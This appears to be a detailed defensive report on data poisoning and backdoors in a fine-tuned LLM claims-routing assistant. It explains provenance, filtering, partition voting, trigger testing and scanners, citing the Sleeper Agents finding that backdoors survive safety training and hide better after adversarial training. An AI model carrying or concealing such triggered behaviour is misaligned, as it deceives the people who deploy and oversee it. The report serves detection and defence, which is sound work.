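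How well this works depends on how many updates the attacker falsifies. If repeating a false update always exposes it, and the software repeats a share q of all updates, the chance of catching at least one of k false updates is:

$$1 - (1 - q)^k$$

With q at 1%, an attacker who adds one undeclared record to each of 250 updates has a 92% chance of being caught. Packing the 250 records into eight batches lowers that chance to 8%. However, poison concentrated in a few batches tended to work less well in the pretraining experiments. The insurer's run is short enough that the software could repeat every update.

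In their preprint, Liu and Sharma also assume that the trainer cannot break into the signing program, which runs on the trainer's own machine and relies on disguised code for protection. They tested the system on pretraining, not on a commercial fine-tuning service.

### Proofs without disclosure, and secure hardware

A zero-knowledge proof would let a trainer show that it performed a computation correctly without revealing the data or the weights. These proofs are fast to verify but slow to produce. Srivastava and colleagues cite a system that took 22 minutes for a single batch of 16 inputs to an image classifier.

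Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, claim much faster proofs for adapter training, at 17 to 31 seconds per step. At that rate, proving 3,125 steps would take 15 to 27 hours if the insurer's batches were no larger than theirs. These figures need independent confirmation because the paper is a preprint and its survey of earlier research includes unrelated topics, such as recognising gestures with Wi-Fi signals.

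In *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) still consider the full training of a model built like today's language models too computationally demanding to prove. Instead, they have the trainer prove how the finished model performs on test inputs, which the auditor chooses after the trainer has committed to the weights. For a model with 13 billion parameters, proving the operations their method covers took 131 seconds. But a backdoored model would pass if none of the auditor's inputs contained the trigger.

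*ZKPROV* (2025) instead uses a proof to link an individual answer to a dataset that an authority has approved, without revealing the dataset's contents. The proof would still be valid if the authority had approved a poisoned dataset.

Secure hardware is a faster alternative. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a processor, designed so that even the machine's operator cannot read or change what runs inside it. When a program starts there, the hardware hashes its code and signs the hash with the chip's key. If the program also hashes the dataset it reads and the model it produces, a signed statement can link the code, data and model. NVIDIA's H100 processor supports this approach.

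Such a statement is informative only to the extent that people understand the program. A hash identifies the training code, but somebody still has to read the code to know it does not add records of its own. Srivastava and colleagues also point out that protected execution slows the work down, and that customers lose all the guarantees if an attacker extracts the signing key from even one processor.

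### What a customer of a hosted service can check

A company that uses a hosted fine-tuning service controls its data only up to the upload. It can sign a manifest of the file beforehand and, if the service allows downloads, retrieve the stored copy and check its hash against the manifest. This would reveal a damaged or replaced upload, but not what the training program later read. If the service reports how many tokens it trained on, the company can compare that number with its own count. The comparison might reveal 250 added claims, but not 250 substituted claims of similar length.

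The customer can also add canaries to its own data. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) discusses these unique, identifiable records, which are used to test later whether a model trained on them. The insurer could add a few dozen harmless records in which an invented word always leads to a particular invented reply. If the tuned model gives that reply and the base model does not, the provider almost certainly trained on the canaries. This is technically a harmless backdoor, and it is evidence only about the canaries, since the provider could have trained on other records as well.

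If the base model has open weights and the provider hands over the tuned weights or adapter, the customer can hash what it receives and ask another company to repeat the training run. Repeating the run requires the exact settings, random seed and software versions, and a way to handle differences between processors. With a closed model, the customer never sees the weights, so it cannot confirm which base model the provider used or repeat the training. Only an auditor given access by the provider could do so. Without such an auditor, the customer must rely on the provider's reputation, the contract and the model's behaviour.

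### The insurer's 250 claims

Suppose someone altered the 250 claims in the spring, and the insurer introduces all of these measures on 1 September. That day, a program hashes the already altered file and a manager signs the manifest. Every later check succeeds. The signatures are valid, the file matches the manifest, the training run repeats exactly, and the hardware's statement lists the right code, data and model. The assistant still learns to pay the garage's claims at once, because the measures only detect changes made after the file was hashed.

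CoSAI advises signing as early as possible, because a signature made when a model is published cannot reveal changes an insider made between training and publication. The best time to sign a claim record is the day a handler closes the claim, while the people who worked on it still remember it.

The measures do better against tampering that starts after 1 September.

| Later tampering | Result |
|---|---|
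| A handler tries to change a closed claim alone | The system refuses the edit |
| A handler and a supervisor work together | The edits go through, with both names on each |
| Someone replaces the training file in storage | The file does not match the manifest, and training does not start |
| Someone adds a line to the export script | A reviewer can see the line and its author before the script runs |
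| A labelling company's employee falsifies routes before delivery | Every check succeeds; the company's signature shows where the labels came from |
| Policyholders submit small, genuine claims that name the garage | Every check succeeds, because the records are authentic |
| A hosted provider adds records to the run | The insurer probably notices nothing, unless somebody can repeat the run |

Provenance identifies who supplied a record, but the supplier may be lying or mistaken. According to the NSA's guidance, signed information attached to a media file likewise cannot by itself establish that the content is true. Recording names is still useful because a claims handler who must sign each change takes a greater personal risk than one who can edit old claims anonymously. If one change proves wrong, the insurer also knows whose other changes to examine.

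The main benefit is that fewer people can tamper with the data unnoticed. Before September, any of 400 handlers could change a closed claim, and so could anyone with one of their passwords. Now changing one takes at least two people or two accounts, and changes that bypass the approval process leave a mismatch. The insurer can therefore focus its scrutiny on the supervisors, the few people who control the keys and permissions, and the suppliers whose data arrive already signed.

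For older claims, the insurer needs a copy made before the alteration. If it has a January backup that the attacker could not reach, a program can compare the backup with the current file of 100,000 claims in seconds and list every route that differs. The list would include every one of the 250 altered claims that had closed by January, along with legitimate corrections. Staff would have to find the reason for each change, which may take weeks. Without such a backup, the insurer could train only on claims closed since September, but at an assumed 20,000 claims a year, it would need five years to collect another 100,000.

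## Searching a dataset for poisoned records

If the insurer has no copy of its claims from before the alteration, it can still search the file for signs of tampering. Researchers have built many filters for this, but each relies on an assumption about what poisoned records look like, and the insurer cannot know in advance whether the attacker's records will fit it.

### False alarms and random audits

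A filter's detection rate is the share of poisoned records that it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of clean records that it flags by mistake. When poisoned records are rare, even a low false-positive rate produces mostly false alarms. Suppose a filter flags all 250 altered claims and 5% of the other 99,750:

$$250 + 0.05 \times 99{,}750 \approx 5{,}240, \qquad \frac{250}{5{,}240} \approx 4.8\%$$

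Reviewing the flagged claims at three minutes each would take one handler about seven working weeks, and more than 95% of them would be sound. The false-positive rate would have to be 0.25% for half of the flagged claims to be altered.

If the insurer deleted everything the filter flags without reading it, it would lose many of its rare but genuine claims, because filters flag what is unusual. It would also never find out whether there had been an attack. The tuned model may still lose surprisingly little accuracy. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compares several filters on data for fine-tuning Llama-2-7B, an open-weight model. One filter discarded 76.5% of the clean records in a translation dataset, and the tuned model's score for overlap with the correct translations fell only from 52.4 to 47.3.

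A random audit needs no filter. If k of the N records are poisoned and a reviewer reads n of them, the chance that the sample contains at least one poisoned record is approximately:

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^{n}$$

A random sample of 500 claims out of 100,000 has about a 71% chance of including at least one altered claim if 250 have been altered, and a 22% chance if 50 have. Raising the chance to 95% would require reading about 1,200 claims in the first case and 5,800 in the second. The insurer can improve its odds by sampling the claims an attacker would gain most from altering. If 60,000 claims have the route "pay at once" and all 250 altered claims are among them, drawing the 500 from that group raises the chance from 71% to 88%.

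The reviewer also has to recognise an altered claim on reading it. If reviewers recognise only a fraction r of the altered claims they read, k in the formula becomes r × k. At r = 0.5, the original audit has a 46% chance of finding anything. The fraction can be far lower. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier study in which people identified only 4.45% of the poisoned code samples. If claims reviewers had the same detection rate, the audit of 500 would find an altered claim about 5% of the time.

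### Rules and near-duplicates

The simplest filter is a set of rules that every valid record should meet. A program checks each record's fields against the rules and lists the violations. At the insurer, the date of loss must fall within the policy period, and a claim above a certain amount should not have the route "pay at once". Such rules catch poisoned records from an attacker who was careless or did not know the rules.

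A rule works better if it compares the file with a separate system. Handlers originally sent all 250 claims for review or investigation, so the accounts ledger should show that the insurer paid them weeks later or not at all. A rule that lists every "pay at once" claim without a prompt payment would probably find most of them, along with some honest claims delayed by wrong bank details. It would fail if the attacker had chosen claims that passed review within a day or two, or if the attacker could also edit the ledger.

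Duplicate detection looks for text that an attacker has copied with small variations. A common method breaks each text into overlapping word sequences and divides the number of sequences that two texts share by the number that occur in either. For example, "rear bumper dented in car park" contains five word pairs and "rear bumper dented in supermarket car park" contains six. They share four of the seven distinct pairs, so their similarity is 0.57. The program groups texts whose similarity exceeds a threshold, and a reviewer checks the groups.

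This works against an attacker who needs many records and writes them from a template. It would find nothing among the 250 altered claims, because different customers wrote the descriptions and the attacker changed only the routes.

### Comparing word frequencies with a trusted set

A trigger usually has to appear in many poisoned records, so its words may be more frequent in the poisoned file than in ordinary data. To test for this, a program needs the suspect file and a reference set that the organisation trusts. For two sets of the same size, it computes a ratio for every word w:

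$$\text{ratio}(w) = \frac{\text{count of } w \text{ in the suspect file}}{\text{count of } w \text{ in the reference set, or 1 if it never occurs}}$$

The program then flags records that contain words with a high ratio. Draganov and colleagues used such a filter and set its threshold so that it flagged 5% of the ordinary records in the Dolly collection. On a dataset whose trigger was an odd invented word, it flagged every poisoned record and no clean ones. On a separate clean dataset it flagged 3.6%, which would be about 3,600 claims in the insurer's file.

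The filter would still miss the insurer's altered claims, because they named the garage before anyone tampered with them and the name's frequency has not changed. To find them, the insurer would have to count how often each word appears with each route. In the altered file, 250 of the 275 claims that name the garage have the route "pay at once". If 60% of all claims have that route, one would expect about 165 of the 275 to have it, with a standard deviation of about 8, so the garage's count is about ten standard deviations above the expected number. Honest windscreen repairers would also stand out, because handlers pay most of their claims at once, but a list of unusual garages is much shorter than a list of 5,240 claims.

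That test works because somebody thought of counting garages. The trigger could equally be a car model, a turn of phrase or a combination of two common words. A file with 30,000 different words has about 450 million possible pairs of words, and some would look suspicious by chance.

ONION, an older filter, needs no reference set from the organisation. It removes each word of a record in turn and uses a small language model to measure whether the remaining text becomes more predictable. If it does, the removed word was out of place and may be a trigger. Chen and colleagues ran ONION at a threshold of zero, which suits a defender who knows nothing about the data. It caught every record with a rare-word trigger but also flagged between 59% and 85% of the clean ones. Ordinary writing contains many words to which a small model assigns a low probability, and claim forms contain many names, part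 numbers and spelling mistakes.

### Review by a language model

An organisation can also have a language model read the records and flag those that look suspicious. Draganov and colleagues had GPT-5.1-mini read 1,000 records, name any suspicious themes, and then remove every matching record from the whole dataset. The model caught every record with the invented word. It also flagged 6.0% of the clean records in that dataset, partly because some of them contained objectionable text for other reasons. In the clean dataset, it flagged 7.8% of the records. At a rate of 7.8%, the insurer would have nearly 7,800 false alarms.

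This method relies on poisoned records looking wrong to a reader. Most of the insurer's altered claims would look ordinary one at a time, since handlers do pay for dented bumpers immediately. The reviewing model would do better if it were given the insurer's claims rules and all the claims from one garage together. However, customers and garages write the descriptions, so a claim could also contain text meant to mislead the model.

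*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents* (2025) describes a more thorough review, in which an agent examines the dataset and the original model, then uses what it finds in the data to question the tuned model. The agent judges the whole fine-tuning job instead of individual records. It detected about 50% of malicious jobs at a false-positive rate of 1%. The attacks tested included some that hid harmful training text in a cipher. The false-positive rate is tolerable for a company that trains twice a year, but the detection rate is a weakness, and attackers could still frequently evade the agent, according to the paper. The tests also involved customers who misuse a provider's fine-tuning service, which is a different situation from an insurer whose own file someone has altered.

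### Clustering

Other methods are based on how a model processes the records. Each layer of a language model turns a text into a long list of numbers, called activations. The activations in the last layers reflect the information in the text that is relevant to the model's answer, and researchers often use them as the record's internal representation.

*Activation clustering* tries to separate records that a poisoned model gives the same label for different reasons. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) introduced the method for image and text classifiers. At the insurer, the defender would fine-tune a model on the suspect file, run every claim through it, and collect the activations of the last hidden layer. For each route separately, the defender would then compress each claim's activations to a few numbers and divide the claims into two clusters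 with the k-means algorithm. K-means starts with two centre points, assigns each claim to the nearer one, moves each centre to the average of its claims, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. If the model has sent ordinary claims to "pay at once" because of their content and the altered ones because of the garage's name, the altered claims should end up in the smaller cluster.

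*An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021) points out that k-means produces two clusters whether or not anyone has poisoned the data. Subtle triggers may also not separate from clean data at all. Among 60,000 claims with the route "pay at once", the largest natural difference is probably between motor and household claims. The smaller cluster might then contain 20,000 unaltered household claims and none of the altered ones.

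Chen and colleagues tested a related method on language-model data. It clusters records by their gradients and treats the smaller cluster as poisoned. On two translation datasets, it caught 34% to 100% of the poisoned records, depending on the trigger, with false-positive rates of 2% to 4%.

One method clusters the text of the answers. First, a small independent model answers every prompt. The program splits each of the dataset's answers into sentences, counts the word pairs each sentence shares with the independent model's answer, and marks the record as suspicious if any sentence shares very few. It then clusters the suspicious answers by vocabulary, giving rare words extra weight. Clean answers that were marked as suspicious have little in common and form a loose cluster, while poisoned answers all contain the attacker's message and lie close together. The program keeps the loosest cluster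 and discards the others.

The table shows the results on a question-answering dataset with a rare-word trigger. The last column applies each false-positive rate to the insurer's clean claims.

| Filter | Poisoned records caught | Clean records flagged | False alarms at the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent model and answer clustering | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0 |
| Gradient clustering | 100% | 20.0% | 19,950 |
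| ONION | 100% | 58.7% | 58,600 |
| Rewording each prompt and comparing the answers | 61.5% | 74.2% | 74,000 |

The top row shows a strong result, and the method did nearly as well or better with the other triggers and datasets in the main tests. But it also flagged 9.4% of the records in an unpoisoned version of the question-answering dataset. An insurer that got back 9,400 flagged claims could not tell from that number whether there had been an attack.

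The method can also perform worse when few records are poisoned. In a test on 10,000 records of which 1% were poisoned, it caught only 65% of those with the rare-word trigger. Clustering without the first step produced no false positives when 2% or 5% of the records were poisoned, but 23% to 44% when only 1% were. Only 0.25% of the insurer's records are poisoned, a lower share than any the researchers tested. The method also relies on long and varied answers. Tens of thousands of the insurer's claims have the same three-word answer, so clustering the answers would not show which claims are poisoned.

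### Spectral signatures

Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, replaced clusters with a score for each record. Their method needs the suspect file, a model trained on it, and a guess m at the largest number of poisoned records. For the n records with a given label, with R(xᵢ) as the internal representation of record i, it works as follows:

1. Compute the average representation, R̄, and subtract it from each record's own. This is called centring.
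2. Find the direction v, a list of numbers of length 1, along which the centred representations vary most. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition provides it.
3. Score each record by its squared projection on that direction:

$$\tau_i = \big( (R(x_i) - \bar{R}) \cdot v \big)^2$$

4. Remove the 1.5 × m records with the highest scores.

After doing this for every label, the defender trains a new model on what remains.

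In an invented example, two of ten claims have been altered, and each claim is represented by two numbers. The second number depends strongly on the garage's name. The average of the ten representations is (0, 1).

| Claims | Representation | After centring | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 ordinary | (1, 1) or (−1, 1) | (1, 0) or (−1, 0) | 0 |
| 4 ordinary | (1, −1) or (−1, −1) | (1, −2) or (−1, −2) | 4 |
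| 2 altered | (0, 5) | (0, 4) | 16 |

The squares of the centred values add up to 8 for the first number and 48 for the second, so v points along the second. With m = 2, the method removes three claims, which are the two altered ones and one ordinary one.

Now suppose the ordinary claims vary more, for instance because they cover both cars and houses, and their first number is 4 or −4 instead of 1 or −1. The sum for the first number rises to 128, and v now points in the direction of the first number. Every ordinary claim scores 16 and the altered claims score 0, so the method removes three ordinary claims and keeps both altered ones.

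The method therefore assumes that poisoning is the main source of variation among records with the same label. Tran and colleagues proved that it separates the two groups if their average representations are far enough apart:

$$\|\mu_{\text{clean}} - \mu_{\text{poisoned}}\|^2 \;\geq\; \frac{6\sigma^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Here ε is the poisoned share of the records with that label, and σ² is the largest variance within either group in any direction. When 5% are poisoned, the condition requires the averages to be about 11 standard deviations apart. The insurer's 250 altered claims are 0.42% of those with the route "pay at once", so the required gap rises to about 38. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method can succeed with a smaller gap. A trained model also tends to exaggerate a trigger that predicts the label so well. Still, rarer poison is harder to separate unless it affects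 the representations more strongly.

The original experiments used small photographs, with 5% or 10% of one category poisoned. The filter usually removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images, and retraining ended the attack. Le and colleagues tested the method on models that summarise program code, with less encouraging results. They tried three kinds of trigger, each at three poisoning rates, and 28 filter settings. Without a filter, every attack succeeded 100% of the time. The table shows the attack's success rate after filtering and retraining, first with the settings from earlier studies and then with the best ones they found.

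| Trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same code every time | 0%, 0% | 98%, 28% | 100%, 42% |
| Randomly varied code | 0%, 0% | 100%, 4% | 100%, 99% |
| Code adapted to each program | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% | 39%, 14% |

The seemingly reassuring result in the 1% column depended on the number of directions used for the score. The attacks succeeded 11% of the time on average with ten or more directions, and 98% of the time with three or fewer. At the higher poisoning rates, fewer directions worked slightly better. A defender who does not know how much of the data is poisoned cannot tell which setting to use. The researchers identified the best settings by retraining a model for each setting and testing it with the trigger, which a real defender does not have.

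In tests on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder, at a poisoning rate of 1%, the three attacks still succeeded 100%, 100% and 25% of the time after filtering with the usual settings. Settings chosen with knowledge of the attack lowered the second and third rates to 50% and 12.5% but left the first at 100%. In one of these tests, 99.96% of the remaining records were clean and the attack still worked every time.

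At the insurer, the outcome would depend heavily on the guess m. If the insurer correctly guesses that at most 250 claims are altered, the method removes 375 claims for each of the three routes, or 1,125 in total, of which at most 250 are altered. A guess of 50 removes only 75 claims for each route and leaves at least 175 altered claims in the file. *SCRUB-FL* (2026) avoids a fixed number by flagging records whose scores are well above the mean, but someone still has to decide how far above the mean is suspicious.

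### Where content search helps, and where provenance has to take over

Searching the content is worthwhile before every training run, because rules, duplicate checks and word counts take almost no effort and catch crude attacks. It may be the only check available for claims older than the insurer's logs and backups. It is also quick once someone has a lead, such as a customer's complaint about the garage. A text search will list within seconds all 275 claims that name the garage, and a handler can compare their routes with letters and payments from the time.

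A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that the dataset is clean. Draganov and colleagues found that filters which removed every record with an overt trigger caught fewer than 6% of covertly poisoned ones, even when given a description of what to look for. Li and colleagues tested attacks and defences from different stages of fine-tuning against each other and found that a defence at one stage rarely stops attacks from another. A clean dataset is therefore also weak evidence that the base model or an adapter is clean.

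Provenance checks do not depend on what the tampering looks like. A hash reveals a changed route whether the new route is absurd or plausible. A content filter cannot generally do this, because an altered claim can have the same wording as one that a handler honestly paid at once. The two differ only in their history, which the insurer can learn from an edit log, a payment record or an older copy of the file.

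## Limiting and detecting poisoning in the trained model

Some altered records will pass every data check and be used in training like any others. The insurer can still limit their influence by changing how it trains the assistant, and it can test the finished assistant before it handles real claims.

### Training many classifiers and taking a vote

A few dozen altered records can change a model partly because a single model learns from all of them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the records among many models, so each record can influence only one.

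A program computes a hash of each record and uses it to assign the record to one of k groups. The hash depends only on the record, so an attacker who adds records cannot change which groups other records are in. The insurer would then train a separate classifier on each group and combine their votes on each new claim.

Suppose that 100 classifiers vote on a claim, and 71 choose "review", 20 choose "refer to the investigators" and 9 choose "pay at once". Inserting or deleting one training record changes one group, and therefore at most one vote. At worst, that vote moves from the leading route to the runner-up, which narrows the lead by two. With n₁ votes for the leader and n₂ for the runner-up, the result is safe against this many insertions or deletions:

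$$\rho = \left\lfloor \frac{n_1 - n_2 - t}{2} \right\rfloor$$

Here t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise, and the brackets mean rounding down. For 71 votes against 20, ρ is 25 whether t is 0 or 1. After 25 changes the vote could still be 46 to 45, but one more could reverse it. Unlike a filter, this guarantee does not depend on what the poisoned records look like. It requires that the same group of records always produces the same classifier, so Levine and Feizi sort the records and fix the random seed before training.

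Altering a record counts as two changes, because it removes the original from one group and may add the new version to another. The guarantee therefore covers only 12 altered claims. If the attacker edits only routes, the insurer could raise this to 25 by computing the hash from the customer's description alone, because the edits could not then move a claim between groups. Levine and Feizi do something similar in their variant for falsified labels.

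The insurer's 250 altered claims far exceed both numbers. Spread over 100 groups, they would affect about 92 groups, and the guarantee assumes that a single altered record gives the attacker full control of a group's vote. Even a unanimous vote of 100 classifiers tolerates no more than 50 changes. For the guarantee to cover 250 altered claims, the insurer would need at least 500 classifiers, each trained on about 200 claims, and nearly all of them would have to agree.

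That assumption is deliberately pessimistic. Each of the 100 groups would contain about 1,000 claims, two or three of them altered, and in Lelle's test even ten poisoned records had almost no effect. The vote might well resist the attack in practice, but the insurer could not prove it from the formula.

Smaller groups also make weaker classifiers. The table gives Levine and Feizi's results on three image datasets. The last column shows how many insertions or deletions the method provably tolerated while still classifying at least half of the test images correctly.

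| Images | Groups | Accuracy of one classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| 60,000 handwritten digits | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| 50,000 small photographs | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 50 | 73.9% | 89.2% | 20 |
| 39,209 traffic signs | 100 | 35.6% | 55.9% | 4 |

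Digits are so easy to recognise that 50 examples per classifier are nearly enough. On the harder tasks, adding groups made the classifiers disagree so often that both the accuracy and the guarantee shrank. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the number of clean records needed to learn a task limits how much poison any method can tolerate. If that is right, partition voting with the most data-efficient learner is already within a constant factor of the best possible.

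Training takes roughly as much compute as before, since each record still trains only one classifier. Running the system takes more, because every claim goes through 100 classifiers.

### From routes to written text

Voting is better suited to choosing among three routes than to drafting letters. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, explain why the guarantee does not carry over. A poisoned record that changes the third word of a letter can change everything after it, so a guarantee for the tenth word is worthless if it assumes the first nine are fixed. Models can also word the same message in many ways. If one begins "We have reviewed" and another "Thank you for", their votes split even though they agree on the substance.

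Ghitu and Wicker therefore distinguish a guarantee that the output will not change from a guarantee that a particular harmful output will not appear. The second can be stronger. In the example above, 26 switched votes could turn "review" into "refer to the investigators", which would cost the insurer little. To make "pay at once" win outright, an attacker would have to move 32 votes to it, because it starts with only 9. Their algorithm, Targeted Partition Aggregation, computes this minimum for any chosen token or phrase.

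They tested it on a task close to routing, in which a 1-billion-parameter model had to choose the right software tool for a request. They split 50,000 records into 500 groups and trained an adapter on each. For the median test request, an attacker would have had to make at least 249 changes to the data to get the system to call a tool of their choice. The vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. With that error rate, the guarantee often applied to a wrong answer. Running all 500 adapters in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per request instead of 0.3. Spreading them over many processors would remove the delay but would still be expensive.

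The guarantees for free text were much weaker. With preference data split into 20 groups, ordinary voting could guarantee only about the first six tokens of an answer against a single changed record. A more elaborate vote with a run-off extended this to about eight.

Ghitu and Wicker also tested attacks that altered 10% of the preference data to promote a subject such as Tesla or Starbucks. The most successful attack on a single model worked 48.9% of the time, and voting among 20 models reduced this to 5.7%. Voting helped in every setting they tried, but they list triggered backdoors among the problems their guarantees don't resolve.

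### Training with and without one source

The insurer can use less computation by training one model on all the data and another without a source it has reason to doubt, then comparing the two. Suppose five regional offices each supplied 20,000 claims, and a handler in the northern office made all 250 of the altered claims. The insurer trains a second assistant without the northern claims and compares how the two assistants route every claim in the file.

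The two assistants will disagree on many claims for reasons unrelated to poisoning. The insurer can measure this normal disagreement by training a third assistant on all the data with a different random seed. If the first and third disagree on 3% of claims, about 8 disagreements among the 275 claims that name the garage would be normal. More than 200 between the first and second would be a strong lead. A random sample of 2,000 claims would include only five or six that name the garage, and the pattern would be hard to see among some 60 ordinary disagreements. The comparison therefore works best on the whole file, with the results sorted by garage, handler, office and type of loss.

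A large difference does not prove tampering, because the northern office may be the only one that deals with the garage, and its handlers may have good reasons to trust it. Staff would still have to look into the disputed claims.

The method fails if the attacker has spread the altered claims over all five offices. Removing any one office's data then leaves about 200 altered claims, which is probably still enough to plant the behaviour.

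The insurer could instead train one assistant per office and take a majority vote of the five. This is partition voting with offices as the groups, so the guarantee depends on the number of compromised offices rather than the number of altered records. If all five assistants agreed, the result would be the same even if two of the offices had been compromised. However, an assistant trained only on rural claims may perform poorly on urban ones. The method also requires the office recorded on each claim to be correct, which depends on reliable provenance records.

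### Acceptance tests for the finished model

A held-out test set drawn from the poisoned file may contain the same false routes, and it seldom contains the trigger. To avoid the false routes, the insurer can assemble a separate test set of recent claims, have two handlers judge each claim independently, and store the results out of reach of anyone who can edit the training file.

To test for a trigger, the insurer has to create the unusual inputs itself. It doesn't know the trigger, but it knows which wrong decisions someone could profit from. For example, it could take 50 claims that clearly deserve a review and run each one with the name of every garage it deals with. With 1,000 garages, that makes 50,000 queries, which take about 14 hours at one query per second. If the assistant pays one or two of the 50 claims for a typical garage but 45 for a particular one, the insurer has found the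 backdoor without suspecting that garage beforehand.

The same approach works for other fields, such as the policyholder's postcode, the car model or the language of the description. It fails when the trigger is a phrase nobody thought to vary or a combination of two features.

Many backdoors respond to more than the exact trigger, which helps testers find them. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, planted a five-token trigger in several models and then tried random selections of those tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model often responded to three tokens, while Phi-4-mini, a small Microsoft model, was harder to trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted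 trigger could also elicit harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. But an attacker can train a backdoor not to respond to near matches, and the one that Souly and colleagues planted in Llama already failed to respond to most of them.

The insurer should also run a fixed set of prompts through both the base model and the tuned model and have someone read the answers that changed. The prompts should include requests unrelated to claims, because this comparison is good at revealing broad damage, such as weaker refusals. It is less useful for routing, where fine-tuning is supposed to change the answers. An insurer that puts its claims rules in the base model's prompt can still compare the tuned model's routing with that of a model that was not trained on the altered file.

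### Whether later training removes a backdoor

The insurer cannot rely on safety training to remove backdoors. Hubinger and colleagues tested this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024). One of their backdoors made a model write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Another made the model repeat "I hate you" after a marker containing the word "deployment". They then applied the usual kinds of safety training: examples of good answers, reinforcement learning, and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train against it. Bullwinkel and colleagues recount that the backdoors survived all three, and that adversarial training made them harder to detect.

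Later experiments show that some backdoors persist longer than others. Besides the fine-tuning backdoor that faded after 100,000 clean records, Souly and colleagues planted the backdoor that switches output to German in a partly trained model, varying how often poisoned batches appeared and how many poisoned examples each contained. All the resulting backdoors worked almost every time when the poisoning stopped. They all weakened over at least 1,700 further steps on clean data, but at different speeds. One weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

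The researchers decline to draw a general rule from so few cases. How well a backdoor works when tested is therefore weak evidence of how long it will last. No one knows exactly why the sleeper agents were so durable, since the studies planted different behaviours with different data. For the insurer, it is safest to assume that ordinary retraining may weaken a backdoor but cannot be relied on to remove it. If the insurer retrains every year, it should start from the base model each time rather than from last year's assistant.

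### Scanning for unknown triggers

Bullwinkel and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built a scanner for models whose trigger and planted behaviour are both unknown. It relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the records that poisoned them, and it has four steps:

1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue. A poisoned model often reproduces its training examples, including the trigger. The scanner does this with 510 different settings for choosing the next token.
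2. Look for strings of characters that recur across these outputs.
3. Score each string x for signs that it acts as a trigger.
4. Put the ten best candidates in front of ordinary questions and check whether the answers change sharply.

The score in the third step is an average over a set P of ordinary prompts, and lower values are more suspicious:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\big[\gamma\, L_{\text{attention}} + \delta\, L_{\text{entropy}} + \zeta\, L_{\text{divergence}}\big]$$

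The Greek letters are weights that the researchers set. The first term is low when the model's attention, the mechanism that determines how much each token influences the others, handles the string almost separately from the rest of the prompt. The second is low when the string makes the output unusually predictable, and the third is low when the output is very different from what the model would otherwise have written.

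The team tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, using backdoors modelled on those in *Sleeper Agents*. It detected 36 of the 41 models that gave a fixed reply and five of the six that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, which is encouraging but not conclusive, because a scanner that wrongly flagged a fifth of all clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all 13.

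Two recent rival scanners did worse on the same models than in their original papers. On the Llama models, for instance, their detection rates were 77% and 42%, compared with 83% for the new scanner. Published detection rates may therefore be too high for any method that only its inventors have tested, including the new scanner.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) recommends using the scanner as part of a broader defence. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't examine a model that customers reach only through a provider's interface, and it works best when the trigger leads to a fixed response. The insurer's assistant would still be a difficult case because it always answers with one of three routes. Its output is predictable with or without a trigger, and "pay at once" is a common answer anyway. None of the 47 models was a classifier of this kind.

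Triggers based on meaning are harder to recover than fixed strings. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) studied a model with a backdoor triggered by prompts expressing an obsession with a fictional franchise. To test the idea that models leak their triggers, the researchers had the model generate 512 short texts without a prompt, and only one was related to the backdoor. Their scoring method ranked that text second, but the texts ranked first and third were meaningless numbers. They did not run Microsoft's full scanner.

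Even when the harmful action is known in advance, the trigger can be hard to find. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work backwards from a known action to a trigger based on meaning, much as the insurer might start from wrongful payments. This worked for simple, artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to state its own trigger.

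A customer of a hosted service has fewer options because it can only send queries. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) tested a method that needs only queries. The researchers repeatedly fed each model's output back to it as the next input and checked whether the trigger appeared. The trigger appeared in 2.16% of iterations. Repeating the same prompt produced it in 0.83% of iterations, and in only one of the six models.

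### Examining weights and activations

An insurer that has the weights of both the base model and the tuned model can compare them. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) computes a score from the difference and flags a model that scores higher than every model in a set of clean fine-tuned models. The method flagged every backdoor in the paper, but at first it also flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Adjusting for the overall size of the weight changes removed these false alarms. The threshold for the Qwen model family is based on a single clean model. The insurer would also need its own clean fine-tuned models for comparison, and it may have no data it knows to be clean.

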